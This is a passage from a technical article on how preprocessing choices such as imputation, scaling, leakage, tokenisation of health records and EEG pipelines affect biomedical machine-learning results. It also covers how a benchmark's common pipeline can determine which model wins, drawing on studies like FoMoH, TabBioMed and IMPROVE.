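When a patient has no earlier value to carry forward, many pipelines insert the average value from the training patients. If doctors order a test mainly for very sick people, this gives an untested and probably healthier patient a value typical of a sick one.

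After missing values are filled in, a model can't distinguish a blood pressure that stayed at 122 from one that nobody checked. Adding a column of ones and zeros that marks which values were measured restores that difference. The column also shows when staff chose to measure, and a model that relies on that pattern may do worse in a hospital where nurses measure everyone hourly.

Scaling brings measurements with different units to a similar size. The usual formula is z = (x − mean) / standard deviation. If the training patients have a mean systolic pressure of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, a pressure of 94 becomes (94 − 120) / 20 = −1.3. This loses no information, because anyone who knows the mean and standard deviation can reverse the calculation. If the pipeline uses each patient's own mean instead, the model loses the patient's overall level, and a steady heart rate of 130 looks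 the same as a steady 70.

Islam, Hanif and Kim (2026), in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, scaled training values to between 0 and 1 using (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum). They clipped test values to the same range, so a reading more extreme than any in training gets the same value as the training extreme. The formula is also sensitive to errors. If the heart rate of 9,999,999 from MIMIC-III stayed in the training data, every normal heart rate would become roughly 0.00001.

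The effect of scaling depends on the model. Neural networks usually train badly on unscaled inputs, whereas a decision tree gives the same predictions with or without scaling because each split only compares a value with a threshold.

For models that cannot take a sequence as input, aggregation replaces the hourly values with a few summaries. The invented patient's pressure has a minimum of 94 and a maximum of 122. The mean of the three real readings is 105, but the mean of the carried-forward column is 113, because the first reading now counts four times. All three summaries could be the same for a patient whose pressure had risen from 94 to 122. Even so, such summaries raised logistic regression's AUROC by almost six points in the YAIB mortality experiment.

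Islam and colleagues measured the effect of several of these steps on records from MIMIC-III. They trained an LSTM to forecast five vital signs one hour ahead, then left out one step at a time. The root mean squared error, a typical size of error on the 0-to-1 scale, was 0.082 with the full pipeline. It rose to 0.112 when they replaced missing values with zeros, 0.128 without resampling and 0.147 without scaling. The error also varied with input length, from 0.121 when the LSTM was given the previous three hours to its lowest value when it was given ten. These figures are only a rough guide, because each comes from a single training run and the same table shows a benefit to the LSTM from removing trends, a step that, according to the paper's methods, was used only for the statistical models.

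### Quantities estimated from the data

The mean of 120 and the standard deviation of 20 have to be estimated from some group of patients. If that group includes the test patients, their values affect both their own inputs and those of the training patients, which is called data leakage. Researchers can prevent this by estimating every such quantity from the training part only and applying it unchanged to the validation and test parts. The same applies to minimums and maximums, fill values, bin boundaries, the list of codes the model accepts and the choice of features. In cross-validation the training part changes in each round, so researchers have to repeat all of these calculations each time.

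Breaking the rule does little harm when the quantity is a mean over thousands of patients, since adding the test patients would hardly change it, but it does great harm when the step uses the outcomes. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman demonstrate this in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (second edition, 2009). They simulated 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 random features unrelated to the classes, so any classifier would have a true error rate of 50%. They picked the 100 features that correlated best with the class across all 50 samples, and only then cross-validated a classifier that gives each sample the class of its most similar neighbour. The average cross-validated error over 50 simulations was 3%.

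Choosing features from all the samples before cross-validation can make random features look predictive by chance. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random feature and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the best 100 of 5,000 such features will have correlations stronger than about 0.33, positive or negative. Because the selection used the held-out samples, the chosen features also correlate with the class in those samples. In the simulation, the correlation within a random group of ten samples averaged 0.28 instead of zero. If researchers choose the features again in each round, without the held-out samples, the error returns to about 50%.

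Leakage is a common mistake. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. In their case study on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression. That advantage largely disappeared after they corrected the errors, which included filling in missing values using the training and test data together.

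Information can also leak backwards in time. In their forecasting study, Islam and colleagues correctly estimated the scaling from the training data only, but they filled gaps of two to six hours by interpolating between the last reading and the next one. In the table above, a model forecasting hour 4 would receive 122, 116, 110 and 104, and could get the right answer, 98, by subtracting another 6. The paper's rules drop an hour only if more than half of the measurements are missing, so windows like this one could stay in the data. Islam and colleagues did not test how much such windows contributed to the LSTM's R² of 0.940.

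Billing codes raise a similar problem. Hospitals can enter or change them after discharge, when the outcome of the stay is known, yet the database links them to the whole admission. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the consequences in *Diagnostic codes in AI prediction models and label leakage of same-admission clinical outcomes*. Because of this problem, Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026) excluded administrative and billing tables from their training records in *Representation Before Training*.

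### Cutting a record into tokens

Decoder models for patient records are transformers that read each record as a sequence of tokens and learn to predict the next one, as language models do. Tokenisation turns the record into that sequence. A common method sorts all training values of a measurement and divides them into deciles, ten groups of equal size.

If a systolic pressure of 98 falls into the lowest tenth, it becomes "decile 1". So does 94, so the tokens no longer show the invented patient's drop between hours 4 and 5. But missing readings don't need to be filled in, because an hour without a reading produces no token.

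An unfused tokeniser writes two tokens for each reading, such as "systolic pressure" and "decile 1", and uses the same ten decile tokens for every kind of measurement. A fused tokeniser has a separate token for each combination, such as "systolic pressure, decile 1". Lee and colleagues tested this choice and several others in 156 training runs on hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV. They used two decoder designs, based on the language models Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and trained each configuration of each design from three random starting points.

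After training each model, Lee and colleagues froze it and took its internal state at the end of a patient's first 24 hours. They fitted simple linear models to that state to predict 17 yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or the start of mechanical ventilation, and 20 quantities, such as the highest heart rate, for hours 24 to 48. They grouped these targets into eight families. They scored the yes-or-no outcomes by AUROC and the quantities by Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

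The table gives the change in score for four of the choices. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Outcome family | Fused instead of unfused deciles | 100 bins instead of 10 (unfused) | Continuous values instead of deciles | CLIF instead of native MIMIC codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital status (AUROC) | +0.004* | 0.000 | −0.050* | +0.010* |
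| Organ support (AUROC) | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.057* | −0.009* |
| Abnormal laboratory values (AUROC) | +0.011 | −0.011 | −0.056* | +0.006 |
| Abnormal vital signs (AUROC) | +0.033* | 0.000 | −0.054* | +0.032* |
| Electrolytes (Spearman) | +0.069* | −0.010 | −0.125* | −0.035* |
| Biomarkers (Spearman) | +0.032* | −0.011 | −0.065* | +0.003 |
| Haematology (Spearman) | +0.099* | −0.010 | −0.162* | +0.029* |
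| Vital signs (Spearman) | +0.114* | −0.002 | −0.094* | +0.099* |

Fusing the measurement and its value improved all eight averages, six of them significantly. The largest gain for a single outcome was for the lowest heart rate on the second day, where the correlation rose from 0.445 to 0.694. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other ways of dividing values into bins, and 38 of the 48 comparisons were significant. For one outcome, dangerously high potassium, fused deciles lowered the AUROC from 0.734 to 0.711, though only 158 test admissions had that outcome.

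### Why one token did better than two

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, found the same advantage in children and traced its cause. They trained eight transformers on records from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, one for each combination of three yes-or-no choices: whether to fuse codes with values, whether to represent time by separate tokens, and whether to include steps such as ordering a test and collecting the sample. Across 74 prediction tasks, fusion raised AUROC by 0.008 on average and helped in 73. It also cut training computation by 39.5% by shortening the sequences.

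Fusing a code and its value into one token could help a model for two reasons. It shortens the sequence, so the model can see more of a patient's history at once. It also means the model does not have to learn that "highest decile" means high blood sugar after "glucose" and failing kidneys after "creatinine". Guo and colleagues gave fused and unfused models the same number of events, and the results did not change, which counts against sequence length as the explanation. When they trained both kinds of model on the codes alone, the two scored about the same. Adding the values improved the fused model by 0.009 but did not improve the unfused model, which had failed to use them.

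Each of the eight configurations had only one training run, and all 74 tasks relied on the same eight models, so 73 wins out of 74 are weaker evidence than they look. Lee and colleagues found the same effect in adults with repeated runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect also held at another hospital. When Guo and colleagues applied the Toronto models to MIMIC-IV, the models did not recognise about 70% of the events, but fusion still gave a gain of 0.008.

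A gain of 0.008 is small, but it is nearly as large as the whole spread between the five mortality models in YAIB.

### Finer bins, continuous values and time

Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between unfused deciles and other ways of binning in any of 40 comparisons. They tried 20, 30 and 100 bins, and also bins arranged around the normal range of each laboratory test, because deciles can group values that carry very different risks. For example, potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0 milliequivalents per litre probably share a decile, although the higher one is far more dangerous to the heart. The AUROC for high potassium, where finer bins should have helped most, was 0.722 with 100 bins and 0.734 with ten.

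The models with 100 bins learned what the bins meant. Their internal representations of the bins lined up from lowest to highest, and a simple classifier could use them to predict, with 93% to 97% accuracy, whether a bin lay inside the normal range. Learning this did not improve the predictions for the second day.

Lee and colleagues also tried encoding values without bins. They scaled each value much like a z-score, but with the median and interquartile range, and multiplied a shared "number" vector by the result. Scores fell in all eight families, by 0.050 to 0.057 in AUROC and by up to 0.162 in correlation. They might have fallen because a typical value scales to zero, which wipes out the vector, but a version that added a learned constant to prevent this did no better. Blending the vectors of the two nearest bins matched plain deciles. Continuous encoding could still work with other settings,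 because Lee and colleagues did not tune the training recipe for each method.

Many tokenisers insert tokens such as "two hours later" between events, but both studies found that these did not help. Lee and colleagues obtained slightly better averages in all eight families when they gave the model only the order of events. In the Toronto data, time tokens lowered AUROC by 0.003 compared with order alone, while attaching the patient's age in days to each event raised it by 0.003. Adding age did not help significantly in MIMIC-IV, probably because the model was trained on children and its training data did not include the ages in MIMIC-IV.

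### A smaller vocabulary

In a third experiment, Lee and colleagues compared admissions recorded in MIMIC-IV's own codes with the same admissions converted to CLIF, the intensive care format described in the previous section. Conversion reduced the vocabulary from 17,752 entries to 397 and cut the training data by 71.4%, from 684.7 million tokens to 195.9 million. Predictions improved for four outcome families, did not change significantly for two, and got worse for organ support and electrolytes. The largest declines included the start of dialysis (−0.050 in AUROC) and the lowest potassium level (−0.075 in correlation).

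A shared format can improve predictions while discarding something that a particular task needs. Lee and colleagues suggest that clinicians chose informative events for CLIF, and that a small vocabulary suits a field with little data. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the conversion changed the choice of events, the grouping of codes and the preprocessing together. The CLIF models also took fewer than half as many training steps, because each of the five passes through the data contained less text.

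The same caution applies to the rest of the study. The fused tokeniser with ten bins had 30,524 entries instead of 19,364, which made the models larger, and the number of training steps also varied. Size alone probably does not explain the gain from fusion, since using 100 bins added another 109 million parameters to the Llama-style models but scored lower than using ten bins in seven of the eight families.

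Lee and colleagues also tested whether the effect of changing the tokeniser differed between the two decoder designs. None of the 136 comparisons showed a significant difference, but with only three runs of each design, the test could have missed one. It did not measure which design predicted better, so it does not show that architecture is unimportant. Both designs were also transformers with the same number of layers and the same width, and a recurrent network or gradient boosting might respond quite differently.

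How developers arrange the tokens for training also affects scores. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, compared arrangements on MIMIC-IV with a fixed transformer architecture. The usual method joins all records end to end and samples stretches of 2,048 tokens, so patients with long histories dominate the training and a stretch can run from one patient into the next. Placidi and colleagues sorted the records by length, gave patients more equal weight, and stopped the model from reading across the boundary between patients. Averaged over four tasks and five random starts, F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) rose by 9.3% and AUPRC by 2.7% relative to the usual method.

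### Brain recordings

Researchers can use electroencephalography (EEG) to test whether these effects extend beyond patient records. Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain signals of a few millionths of a volt, mixed with much larger signals from blinks and muscles. Researchers usually filter out slow drifts and fast noise, subtract a reference signal from every electrode (re-referencing), remove artefacts such as blinks, and cut the recording into windows. A classifier then predicts, for example, which of two pictures the person was looking at.

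Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2025), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, ran EEG recordings of 40 people from seven experiments through 2,592 preprocessing pipelines. They then trained two kinds of classifier: EEGNet, a small neural network, and logistic regression applied to each moment separately. A stricter filter against slow drifts improved both. Filtering out almost everything above 6 hertz helped logistic regression but not EEGNet, and the choice of reference had a fairly weak effect. With no preprocessing beyond each classifier's own scaling, EEGNet did well above its average across pipelines, while logistic regression did badly. Kessler and colleagues scored the two classifiers with different metrics, so their results do not show which was better.

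Removing artefacts lowered the scores of both. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell whether a target was on the left or right of a screen. People tend to glance towards the target, and the electrodes pick up the eye movement, so the classifier can rely on that instead of brain activity. The pipeline with the highest score may therefore be the wrong one for a neuroscientist, although someone building a device to control a computer might not mind.

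An earlier experiment produced a different result for raw data. In *The more, the better?*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2024) trained four neural networks on six tasks and always tested them on people whose data were not used in training. Plain filtering had the best average rank for all four networks. With EEGNet, raw data did significantly worse than every other pipeline on three tasks. EEGNet's accuracy in detecting Parkinson's disease was near 50% on raw data, no better than guessing, compared with about 67% after filtering and artefact removal. Most of the tasks used minutes of rest instead of short responses to a stimulus, which may explain why the two studies differ. Neither study varied window length.

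Preprocessing can also change individual predictions. In *Same Brain, Different Prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained EEGNet on data from one pipeline, then tested it on the same recordings processed by 128 pipelines. In a task with four imagined movements, 42% of predictions changed on average, and accuracy ranged from 25.7%, about chance, to 49.7%. In a task where EEGNet was right 83% of the time, only 2.6% changed. Hou and colleagues did not retrain the network for each pipeline, so their results show what can happen when a laboratory applies a finished model to data it has preprocessed differently.

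The effect is not universal. Large pretrained EEG models come with their own preprocessing recipes. For example, *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) lists one model that takes 256 samples a second and scales them to between −1 and 1, and another that takes 200 and divides by 100 microvolts. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 such models and untrained copies of them on the same recordings under four combinations of filtering and scaling. The benefit of pretraining changed by no more than 0.01 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the four combinations were fairly similar, and none included the artefact removal that lowered scores in the work of Kessler and colleagues.

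## One preprocessing pipeline for all models, or each model's own

Pretrained EEG models expect signals at different sampling rates and scales. Researchers comparing them must either give every model identically preprocessed recordings or preprocess the recordings separately for each model, as its developers intended. Researchers who compare models on patient records, gene activity or drug data face the same choice, and they disagree about which option is fair.

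### The case for identical inputs

If every model receives the same table and the same split, a difference in score must come from the models, their training or chance, not from better-prepared data.

This argument is strongest when the inputs differ in information. A model that receives blood test results has more information than one that receives only diagnoses, so its higher score may have nothing to do with its architecture. Differences in the form of the inputs, such as the summaries that YAIB gives its simple models, are easier to defend.

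The choice of a common pipeline can favour some models over others. For example, a benchmark that gave every model unscaled values would put the neural networks at a disadvantage.

### The case for each model's own inputs

Some models cannot run on a common input. One drug response model, for example, needs biological pathway data that competing models do not use.

Pretrained models are the hardest to fit into a shared pipeline. A model pretrained on patient records has learned vectors only for the codes in its vocabulary. When Guo and colleagues moved their Toronto models to MIMIC-IV, the best reached an average AUROC of 0.815 over 13 tasks. The same architecture reached 0.842 when they trained it from scratch on MIMIC-IV, with a vocabulary built from that hospital's codes. Part of the gap is probably because the Toronto models were trained on children, while MIMIC-IV covers adults.

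A pretrained model can be unusable if its preprocessing is poorly documented. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) considered testing the published weights of MOTOR, a pretrained model for patient records, at Columbia University's medical centre. They could not because they had too little information about the units of the laboratory tests in MOTOR's original training data.

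A pretrained model's preprocessing is part of the method, and a benchmark that replaces it tests a system that nobody would use. This is a good reason to compare complete systems, each with its own inputs, but such a comparison can't show whether the architecture is responsible for the result. Developers who claim that a new architecture is better can train the older one on the new inputs and report the remaining difference in performance.

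Letting each model keep its own inputs also favours the model that the developers know best. Developers usually know what their own model needs but may use default preprocessing for its rivals. The comparison is fair only if every model gets a similar amount of effort.

### How the common pipeline can choose the winner

Statisticians describe a comparison of this kind with two factors, the model and the preprocessing:

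score = average + model effect + preprocessing effect + interaction

The interaction is what remains after the other three terms. It is large when a pipeline suits one model better than another. In this invented example, two models run under two pipelines, P and Q:

| AUROC (invented) | With P | With Q | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.830 |
| Model B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.835 |
| Mean | 0.815 | 0.850 | 0.8325 |

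The four scores average 0.8325. The model effects, measured as differences from that average, are −0.0025 for A and +0.0025 for B. The preprocessing effects are −0.0175 for P and +0.0175 for Q. Without an interaction, A with Q would score 0.8325 − 0.0025 + 0.0175 = 0.8475. It scores 0.86, so the interaction for that pair is +0.0125. The interaction is also +0.0125 for B with P, and −0.0125 for the other two pairs.

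If the organisers of a benchmark choose P as the common pipeline, model B wins by 0.03, but if they choose Q, model A wins by 0.02. Both models receive identical inputs in each case, but the choice of pipeline determines which one wins.

The formula also shows when the winner changes. A's lead over B is the difference between their model effects (−0.005) plus the difference between their interactions, which is +0.025 under Q and −0.025 under P. The winner changes here because the interaction difference is larger in magnitude than the model-effect difference. In the earlier invented example, Q added 0.05 to both models, so the interaction was zero and the same model would have won under any common pipeline.

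Averaging over the pipelines does not show which model is better either. B's mean is 0.005 higher, but this lead depends on which pipelines the organisers included, and adding a third one similar to Q could put A ahead.

### Three designs and their costs

Suppose a group has five models and four pipelines and trains each combination from three random starting points. Its options are:

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open | Training runs |
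|---|---|---|---|
| Identical inputs | Which model is best with one particular pipeline | Whether another pipeline would change the winner | 15 |
| Own inputs, equal tuning effort | Which complete system is best | Whether the model or its inputs made the difference | 15, plus a search for each model's best inputs |
| Every model with every pipeline | How much comes from the model, the pipeline and their interaction | Whether the result extends to other models and pipelines | 60 |

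Hyperparameter tuning multiplies all three figures.

In the invented example, a fair search for the best inputs would select Q for both models, and A would lead by 0.02. If B's developers had published it with P and nobody had tried other inputs, A's lead would seem to be 0.03.

The crossed design gives the fullest answer, but only with repeated runs. A single run per cell cannot distinguish an interaction of 0.0125 from variation caused by random initialisation. The number of runs required can also force compromises elsewhere. Lee and colleagues needed 156 training runs, which left too few resources for a wide hyperparameter search, so every configuration shared one model size and training schedule. Their study found no interaction between tokeniser and architecture, but it compared only two similar transformers.

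Guo and colleagues tested their three preprocessing choices in combination, but on only one architecture, a transformer. They left interactions out of their main statistical model because they considered the choices separate design questions. Their gains of 0.007 to 0.008 are therefore averages for that transformer, and another kind of network might gain more or less.

### Six models for health records

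Jeanselme and colleagues let each model keep its own inputs. Their benchmark, which first appeared as FoMoH, uses records from 1986 to 2023 for about 6.7 million patients at Columbia's medical centre, and data on about 365,000 patients from MIMIC-IV.

They defined 14 tasks. Three concern hospital stays: death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. The other 11 concern diseases, such as heart attack, pancreatic cancer, type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia. For each disease, they included only patients who already had a risk factor or related diagnosis. This makes prediction harder but closer to the decision a doctor faces. MIMIC-IV supports six of the tasks.

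Jeanselme and colleagues trained six models from scratch on each dataset, so none depended on another hospital's vocabulary. Each model had about 120 million parameters and represented each patient as 768 numbers. They then froze the models and fitted a logistic regression to these representations, using up to 100,000 labelled examples per task. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and gradient boosting on event counts and other simple summaries of the records, and kept the best of four baselines for each task.

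All six models had the same patients, tasks, split, model size and final classifier, but not the same inputs. The table gives each model's average rank by AUROC among the seven entries (1 is best), and its average AUROC over Columbia's tasks.

| Model | Records it receives | Format | Rank, Columbia | Rank, MIMIC-IV | AUROC, Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | all types | MEDS | 1.79 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
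| CEHR-GPT | visits, diagnoses, procedures, drugs | OMOP | 3.43 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Best baseline | counts and summaries | MEDS | 3.57 | 4.33 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA | all types | MEDS | 3.79 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| Mamba | all types | MEDS | 3.86 | 4.50 | 0.75 |
| CEHR-BERT | visits, diagnoses, procedures, drugs | OMOP | 4.71 | 5.00 | 0.73 |
| CORE-BEHRT | visits, diagnoses, drugs | its own | 6.86 | 6.83 | 0.68 |

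Jeanselme and colleagues say they used two data formats to make the comparison fair. Columbia stores its records in OMOP with standard codes, but the program that converts them to MEDS gives priority to the hospital's original codes, such as the billing codes ICD-9 and ICD-10. One original code can correspond to several standard codes, and one standard code to several original codes. CEHR-BERT and CEHR-GPT were developed with standard codes, so feeding them original codes might have lowered their scores. MOTOR, LLaMA and Mamba came from work that used MEDS.

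Jeanselme and colleagues' decision is fair in the sense that each model runs under the conditions its developers intended. Someone who wants identical inputs could reasonably call it unfair, because the two groups of models receive different codes for the same diagnosis. The decision suits the researchers' aim of finding out what existing models can do for a hospital.

Giving each model its own preprocessing also makes the results hard to explain. CEHR-GPT predicted long stays at Columbia with an AUROC of 0.870, against 0.799 for LLaMA, although LLaMA received laboratory results and CEHR-GPT did not. The two models have similar architectures and both learn by predicting the next token, but only CEHR-GPT's records contain tokens that count the days within a hospital stay. These tokens could plausibly explain its lead, but the models also differ in their codes, the types of record and the length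 of history they can take.

The comparison between LLaMA and Mamba is closer to a controlled one. Both models take all types of record, tokenise them in the same way and predict the next token, but Mamba replaces the transformer's attention layers with layers that update a running summary of the sequence. At Columbia their average AUROCs were equal to two decimal places. Changing the architecture seems to have mattered little when the inputs were nearly the same, though this is only one pair of models.

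MOTOR leads on both datasets. Jeanselme and colleagues point to its handling of time, which they call a promising direction for architecture. MOTOR also differs in its training goal, predicting when each of about 8,000 medical codes will next appear, and in its tokens, which include each code's broader categories. The researchers acknowledge that it is "difficult to isolate which design choices drive gains" and recommend benchmarking each choice separately.

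A hospital can use the results without knowing what caused them. MOTOR ranked first for discrimination but was among the worst of the six pretrained models for calibration. A simple baseline beat all six for schizophrenia (0.807, against 0.759 for MOTOR) and for a form of leukaemia.

### Ninety-four biomedical tables

*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) separates shared from model-specific preprocessing differently. Its benchmark has 94 public datasets from eight fields, including clinical records, drug discovery, genomics and single-cell data. Each dataset is a table with one row per patient, sample, cell or molecule. The tables have between 50 and 226,342 rows and between 3 and 39,969 columns.

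The benchmark standardises all data preparation up to the finished table. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues removed columns that would reveal the answer, fixed the splits and turned complex data into columns. In most of the drug tasks, for example, each molecule becomes a row of ones and zeros that mark which chemical fragments it contains. Most missing values are left unfilled. The benchmark uses the same metrics for all models and gives each the same time limit for tuning, with up to 100 configurations besides its default.

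From there on, the 23 models go separate ways:

- **Linear models and other classical baselines** receive the full standard treatment. The pipeline fills each gap from the five most similar training rows, gives every category its own column and scales the numbers.
- **Gradient boosting** (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) receives the gaps as they are, without scaling, because these programs have their own way of handling missing values.
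- **Two newer neural networks**, RealMLP and TabM, fill gaps with the training average. RealMLP also gets columns that mark where the gaps were.
- **Tabular foundation models** mostly do their own preprocessing. These are networks pretrained on many other tables, and most of them take the labelled training rows as part of their input.

For every model, the pipeline estimates fill values and scales from the training data alone.

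Foundation models took five of the first seven places by average rank among the 21 models that could run on every type of task. But the first ten, which include LightGBM and CatBoost, did not differ significantly from one another. The top model also depends on how the results are summarised. TabICLv2 has the best average rank, TabDPT the best average normalised score and RealTabPFNv2.5 the best rating from pairwise comparisons.

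Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues then tested whether one more preprocessing step would change the picture. They took the 36 datasets with more than 2,000 columns and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many correlated columns with a smaller number of combinations that keep most of the variation. They kept at most 500 combinations and gave three foundation models the same tuning budget with and without PCA:

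| Model | Datasets with both results | Better with PCA | Worse with PCA | Change in AUROC, SARS-CoV-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 35 | 26 | 9 | +0.114 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 30 | 8 | 22 | −0.035 |
| RealTabPFNv2.5 | 31 | 9 | 21 | −0.061 |

The last column covers one dataset, on which the models predict whether an antibody fragment binds to SARS-CoV-2. PCA shifted the gap between TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5 on this task by almost 0.15 in TabICLv2's favour. This is a real case of the interaction in the invented example, although the changes alone are not enough to tell whether PCA also changed which model scored higher.

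TabICLv2 has no built-in step of this kind, whereas both TabPFN models already select subsets of columns and can add combined ones. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference but did not test it directly. The interaction also depends on the data, since all three models improved on the five genetic datasets with more than 25,000 columns.

The main ranking uses no external PCA, and TabICLv2 and RealTabPFNv2.5 are almost tied in it, with average ranks of 8.01 and 8.05. Applying PCA to every wide table would probably have put TabICLv2 further ahead, and that rule would have looked just as neutral. A better solution is to include PCA as an option in every model's tuning search and choose whether to use it based on validation performance. TabICLv2 could then use PCA where it helps, and the TabPFN models could omit it.

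Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues note that their comparisons hold only for the tables they supplied, so a model that reads molecules or protein sequences directly might beat everything in the ranking. They add that the preprocessing options may not match each field's specialised routines, and that public data may differ from what hospitals see. Some runs failed for lack of time or memory, and TabPFNv2.5 produced results on only 83 of the 94 datasets. They also disclose that some of the benchmark's developers helped build two of the models in it, iLTM and HyperFast. A shared time limit for tuning reduces the advantage this familiarity can bring but can't remove it.

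The main benchmark took about 5,300 hours of computing, 95% of it for tuning and the final refits. Running every model under a second complete pipeline would roughly double the computing time.

### Matching the design to the question

The design of Jeanselme and colleagues is enough for a hospital choosing a complete system. A researcher testing one preprocessing step can keep the architecture fixed, as Guo and colleagues did.

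To show that one architecture is better than another, researchers need at least part of the crossed design. They can run the new model and its strongest competitor with both pipelines, repeating each of the four combinations several times. If the same model performs better with both pipelines, its lead does not depend on the choice between them. If the better model differs between pipelines, researchers should publish the results for all four combinations, because results from one pipeline alone would be incomplete.

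Such a test would be practical for the Columbia benchmark, because pretraining LLaMA on Columbia's records took 1.3 days. The group could train LLaMA again on CEHR-GPT's version of the records, with the standard codes and the day tokens. If its AUROC for long stays rose from 0.799 to about 0.87, the inputs would explain CEHR-GPT's lead. If it stayed near 0.80, the lead would have to come from the remaining differences between the two models or from how the group trained them.

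## Common training code and equal tuning

Retraining LLaMA on CEHR-GPT's version of the Columbia records would take little work only if the code kept training separate from data preparation. Research groups usually write code to produce the results of one paper. Often a single script reads a data file, drops incomplete rows, scales the rest, splits them at random, trains the network and prints a score.

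In a hypothetical case, another group wants to test such a model on its own split. The script scales the data before splitting them, so the group has to reverse the two steps to prevent leakage. The learning rate is hard-coded, with no record of how many values the developers tried. The script also loads a file from a folder on the developers' own computer. Each repair is minor but could accidentally change the model, and comparing ten models means making such repairs for each one.

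### Reusing 17 published models

Overbeek, Partin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Reusability of Deep Learning-Based Monotherapy Drug Response Prediction Models*, measured how much work this takes. From a list of more than a hundred neural networks for drug response, they chose 17 with public code and at least basic instructions. Each researcher took one or two models, installed the software, ran the code and tried to reproduce the main scores from the original paper. They also graded each code repository from 1 (nothing useful) to 4 (complete) in three categories:

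| Number of models with each grade | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of required software | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Instructions for each step | 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Preprocessing scripts and raw data | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Only SWNet earned a 4 in every category. (Eight models have the top grade for preprocessing in the paper's text, but only three do in its results table.) Four repositories had no information about the software they needed, so the researchers found working versions by trial and error or by writing to the developers. Even a complete list can go out of date. DRPreter's instructions specified a version of the PyTorch library that the usual installation tool no longer supported.

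Seven repositories lacked some or all of the preprocessing scripts. Users can often still rerun these models on the prepared files the developers supply, but they have to guess the missing steps before applying the models to another dataset.

Setting up a model took a median of four hours, not counting training. DualGCN took 12 hours, while DrugCell took about six minutes because its developers had packaged it in a container, a file that bundles a program with all the software it needs.

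Eleven of the 17 models came within 5% of their published scores on every metric the researchers checked. DrugCell, the easiest to run, had the largest gap, about 14% on a rank correlation. BiG-DRP's error differed from the published figure because the paper reported it on standardised IC50 values and the code computed it on unstandardised ones. For TCRP, the researchers checked the drug with the best published correlation, 0.56, and obtained 0.53. Another group had earlier obtained 0.38, but had to tune the model again because TCRP's developers had not published their final hyperparameters.

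These results probably make the field look better than it is. Overbeek and colleagues left out models without public code, models whose preprocessing was too vague to follow, and models they could not get to run. Reproducing a score on the original data is also easier than retraining a model on new data, which a comparison requires.

### Three scripts for every model

Several of the same researchers then rebuilt a set of models around a common structure for the IMPROVE project. The benchmark that Partin and colleagues published in January 2026 covers six neural networks (DeepCDR, DeepTTC, GraphDRP, HiDRA, tCNNs and UNO) and one model built with LightGBM. The data come from five drug screens:

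| Screen | Drugs | Cell lines | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRPv2 | 494 | 720 | 286,665 |
| GDSCv1 | 294 | 546 | 171,940 |
| GDSCv2 | 168 | 470 | 114,644 |
| CCLE | 24 | 411 | 9,519 |
| gCSI | 16 | 312 | 4,941 |

Partin and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to the measurements from all five screens and discarded poor fits. They summarised each remaining curve by the area under it over a fixed range of doses, scaled to between 0 and 1. A low value means the drug worked well. The molecular descriptions of the cell lines all come from the public DepMap portal.

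Every model has to consist of three separate scripts:

1. The preprocessing script reads the benchmark data and writes training, validation and test files in the format that the model needs.
2. The training script reads the training and validation files and saves the trained model, its predictions for the validation data and their scores.
3. The inference script applies the trained model to the test file and saves the predictions and scores.

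Since the scripts have the same inputs and outputs for every model, one program can run any model, whatever its internal code. IMPROVE's guide for new users shows how to run LightGBM with three commands, one per script. The scripts on IMPROVE's *GraphDRP* page have the same names with a different prefix.

Users control the scripts through three tiers of parameters. General parameters apply in any scientific field and include the location of the files that define the data split. Drug response parameters, according to IMPROVE's *Preprocess API*, include the response file and the column that identifies each cell line. Model-specific parameters apply to only one model. A shared Python package, improvelib, reads all three tiers from the command line, a settings file or built-in defaults, in a fixed order of priority, and helps log the conditions of each experiment.

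The same package contains the loaders that all models must use to read the benchmark files. For each screen, Partin and colleagues randomly split the data ten times into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data. They stored the splits as lists of row numbers, and every model uses the same lists.

HiDRA groups genes by biological pathway, so it needs a list of the genes in each pathway, which the benchmark does not contain. Its preprocessing script accepts an optional path to that list and combines the list with the benchmark data. The other models do not use this option.

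The structure also ties the scaling to the training data. GraphDRP's preprocessing script saves the scale of the gene activity values with the prepared data, so a cell line's input values can differ slightly depending on which screen supplied the training data.

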